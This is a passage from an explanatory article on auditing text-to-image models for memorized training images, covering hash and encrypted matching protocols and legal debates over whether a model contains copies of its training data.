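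These results show that a test with the original caption is not enough to confirm a developer's claim that a method has removed a memorized image. They don't show that most models hold many undiscovered images, because the researchers already knew that the models had memorized these pictures before pruning. The search also requires the target image and access to the model's weights, so someone who can only type prompts into a website can't run it.

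### Who can run an audit

If the training set is public, as with LAION or MONET, anyone with enough computing power can run both kinds of audit and look at the matched images. The main practical limits are that collections of links shrink as websites take pictures down, and that good prompts are scarce. Kowalczuk and colleagues describe Stable Diffusion 1.4 as the only model with a comprehensive public list of memorized prompts.

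A developer has the training images, the captions and the weights, and can retrain the model to test whether removing duplicates reduces replication, as OpenAI did for DALL·E 2. Outsiders then have to trust the developer's choice of prompts and threshold, and its decision about what to publish.

A developer that won't release its training images could release their hashes instead. Outsiders could hash generated pictures and search the list, but they couldn't look at a matching training image to see whether the match was real. They would also be limited to the developer's choice of fingerprint, because nobody can compute an SSCD descriptor from a 64-bit pHash. Hashes can also reveal private information. *Provenance Detection for AI-Generated Images* warns that a leaked hash of a generated picture may allow someone to reconstruct part of its prompt. Anyone with a photograph could check it against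 a list of training hashes, which would help an artist but could expose a patient whose scan was used.

Encrypted matching can keep the hashes secret. The same paper describes a protocol between the owner of an image generator and a regulator:

1. Each party contributes a share of a joint encryption key, so that neither can decrypt anything alone.
2. The owner encrypts the hashes with the joint key and stores them in a database.
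3. Someone with a picture to check encrypts its hash with the same key.
4. The software calculates the Hamming distances on the encrypted hashes, without decrypting them.
5. The two parties combine their shares to decrypt the answer, which reveals only whether the database contains a close match.

The protocol is meant to trace generated pictures, so its database contains hashes of a model's outputs. For an output audit, the developer would instead fill the database with hashes of training images, and the auditor would submit the generated pictures.

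Calculations on encrypted data are slow, and *Provenance Detection for AI-Generated Images* lists the extra computation as a limitation. An audit of 10,000 pictures against 2 billion training images would need 20 trillion encrypted comparisons, unless an index reduced the number. False matches are also common in large galleries, and a yes-or-no answer gives no way to spot them. As a partial solution, the paper suggests also storing encrypted copies of the images and letting the parties decrypt one together when the distance is very low.

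Encryption also can't prove that the list is complete. A developer that left out its most sensitive images would pass the audit more easily. The regulator would need some way to check the list against the files used in training.

### What counts as a copy in law

Copyright disputes raise the separate questions of whether an output copies a work and whether the model itself contains a copy. The second question matters because, if the model is a copy, distributing its weights could infringe copyright even if nobody generates the picture.

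*The Files are in the Computer* (Cooper and Grimmelmann, 2024) defines memorization for lawyers. Under its definition, a model has memorized a piece of training data if it is possible to reconstruct from the model a near-exact copy of a substantial portion of that specific piece. A fingerprint match can support the "near-exact" part, and a search for partial copies can help assess the "substantial portion" part. Meeting the "specific" part requires evidence that the model learned from that work, which resemblance alone may not provide.

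Cooper and Grimmelmann use "extraction" for copies that a user deliberately makes the model generate, and "regurgitation" for copies that appear regardless of the user's intent. Ordinary output audits mostly look for these. "Reconstruction" covers copies obtained by any means, including unusual ones like the embedding search. Under this definition, a pruned model that still yields a photograph after such a search has memorized it. They also argue that, under US copyright law, a model is a copy of whatever it has memorized.

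In *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*, Lemley and Cooper (2026) expect US courts to apply a narrower test, under which a model contains a copy of a work only if the work is straightforward to extract. They discuss language models, and contrast books that a model reproduces almost word for word after a short prompt with books that don't appear after thousands of attempts. They consider the legal answer much less certain for works between these extremes, which take hundreds or thousands of prompts to extract. They caution that a failed extraction doesn't prove the work is absent, since later methods may succeed.

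Applied to images, this test would probably cover a photograph that the model produces nearly every time it is given the caption, but is less likely to cover one that appears only after a search that uses the photograph itself. Lemley and Cooper point out that a word processor can produce *Hamlet* only if someone types *Hamlet*, so nobody would say that the program contains the play. The more information about a work the user has to supply, the weaker the case that the model contained it. *Finding Dori* addresses this concern experimentally with a 50-step limit and control images.

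Courts have only begun to consider whether a model is, or contains, a copy of its training data. In November 2025, a Munich court held that OpenAI's model contained copies of song lyrics, a decision now under appeal. The same month, an English court held in *Getty Images v Stability AI* that Stable Diffusion was not itself an infringing copy of Getty's pictures. Lemley and Cooper wrote in July 2026 that US courts had not yet faced the issue.

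Haviv, Elkin-Koren and colleagues (2026) report in *We Should Separate Memorization from Copyright* that the Munich court relied heavily on computer science research and the English court on testimony from technical experts. Either kind of evidence could include fingerprint matches. An expert presenting a match would need to explain the threshold, the baseline for ordinary resemblance and the number of copies in the training set, because a similarity score alone doesn't establish that the model learned from the claimant's picture.
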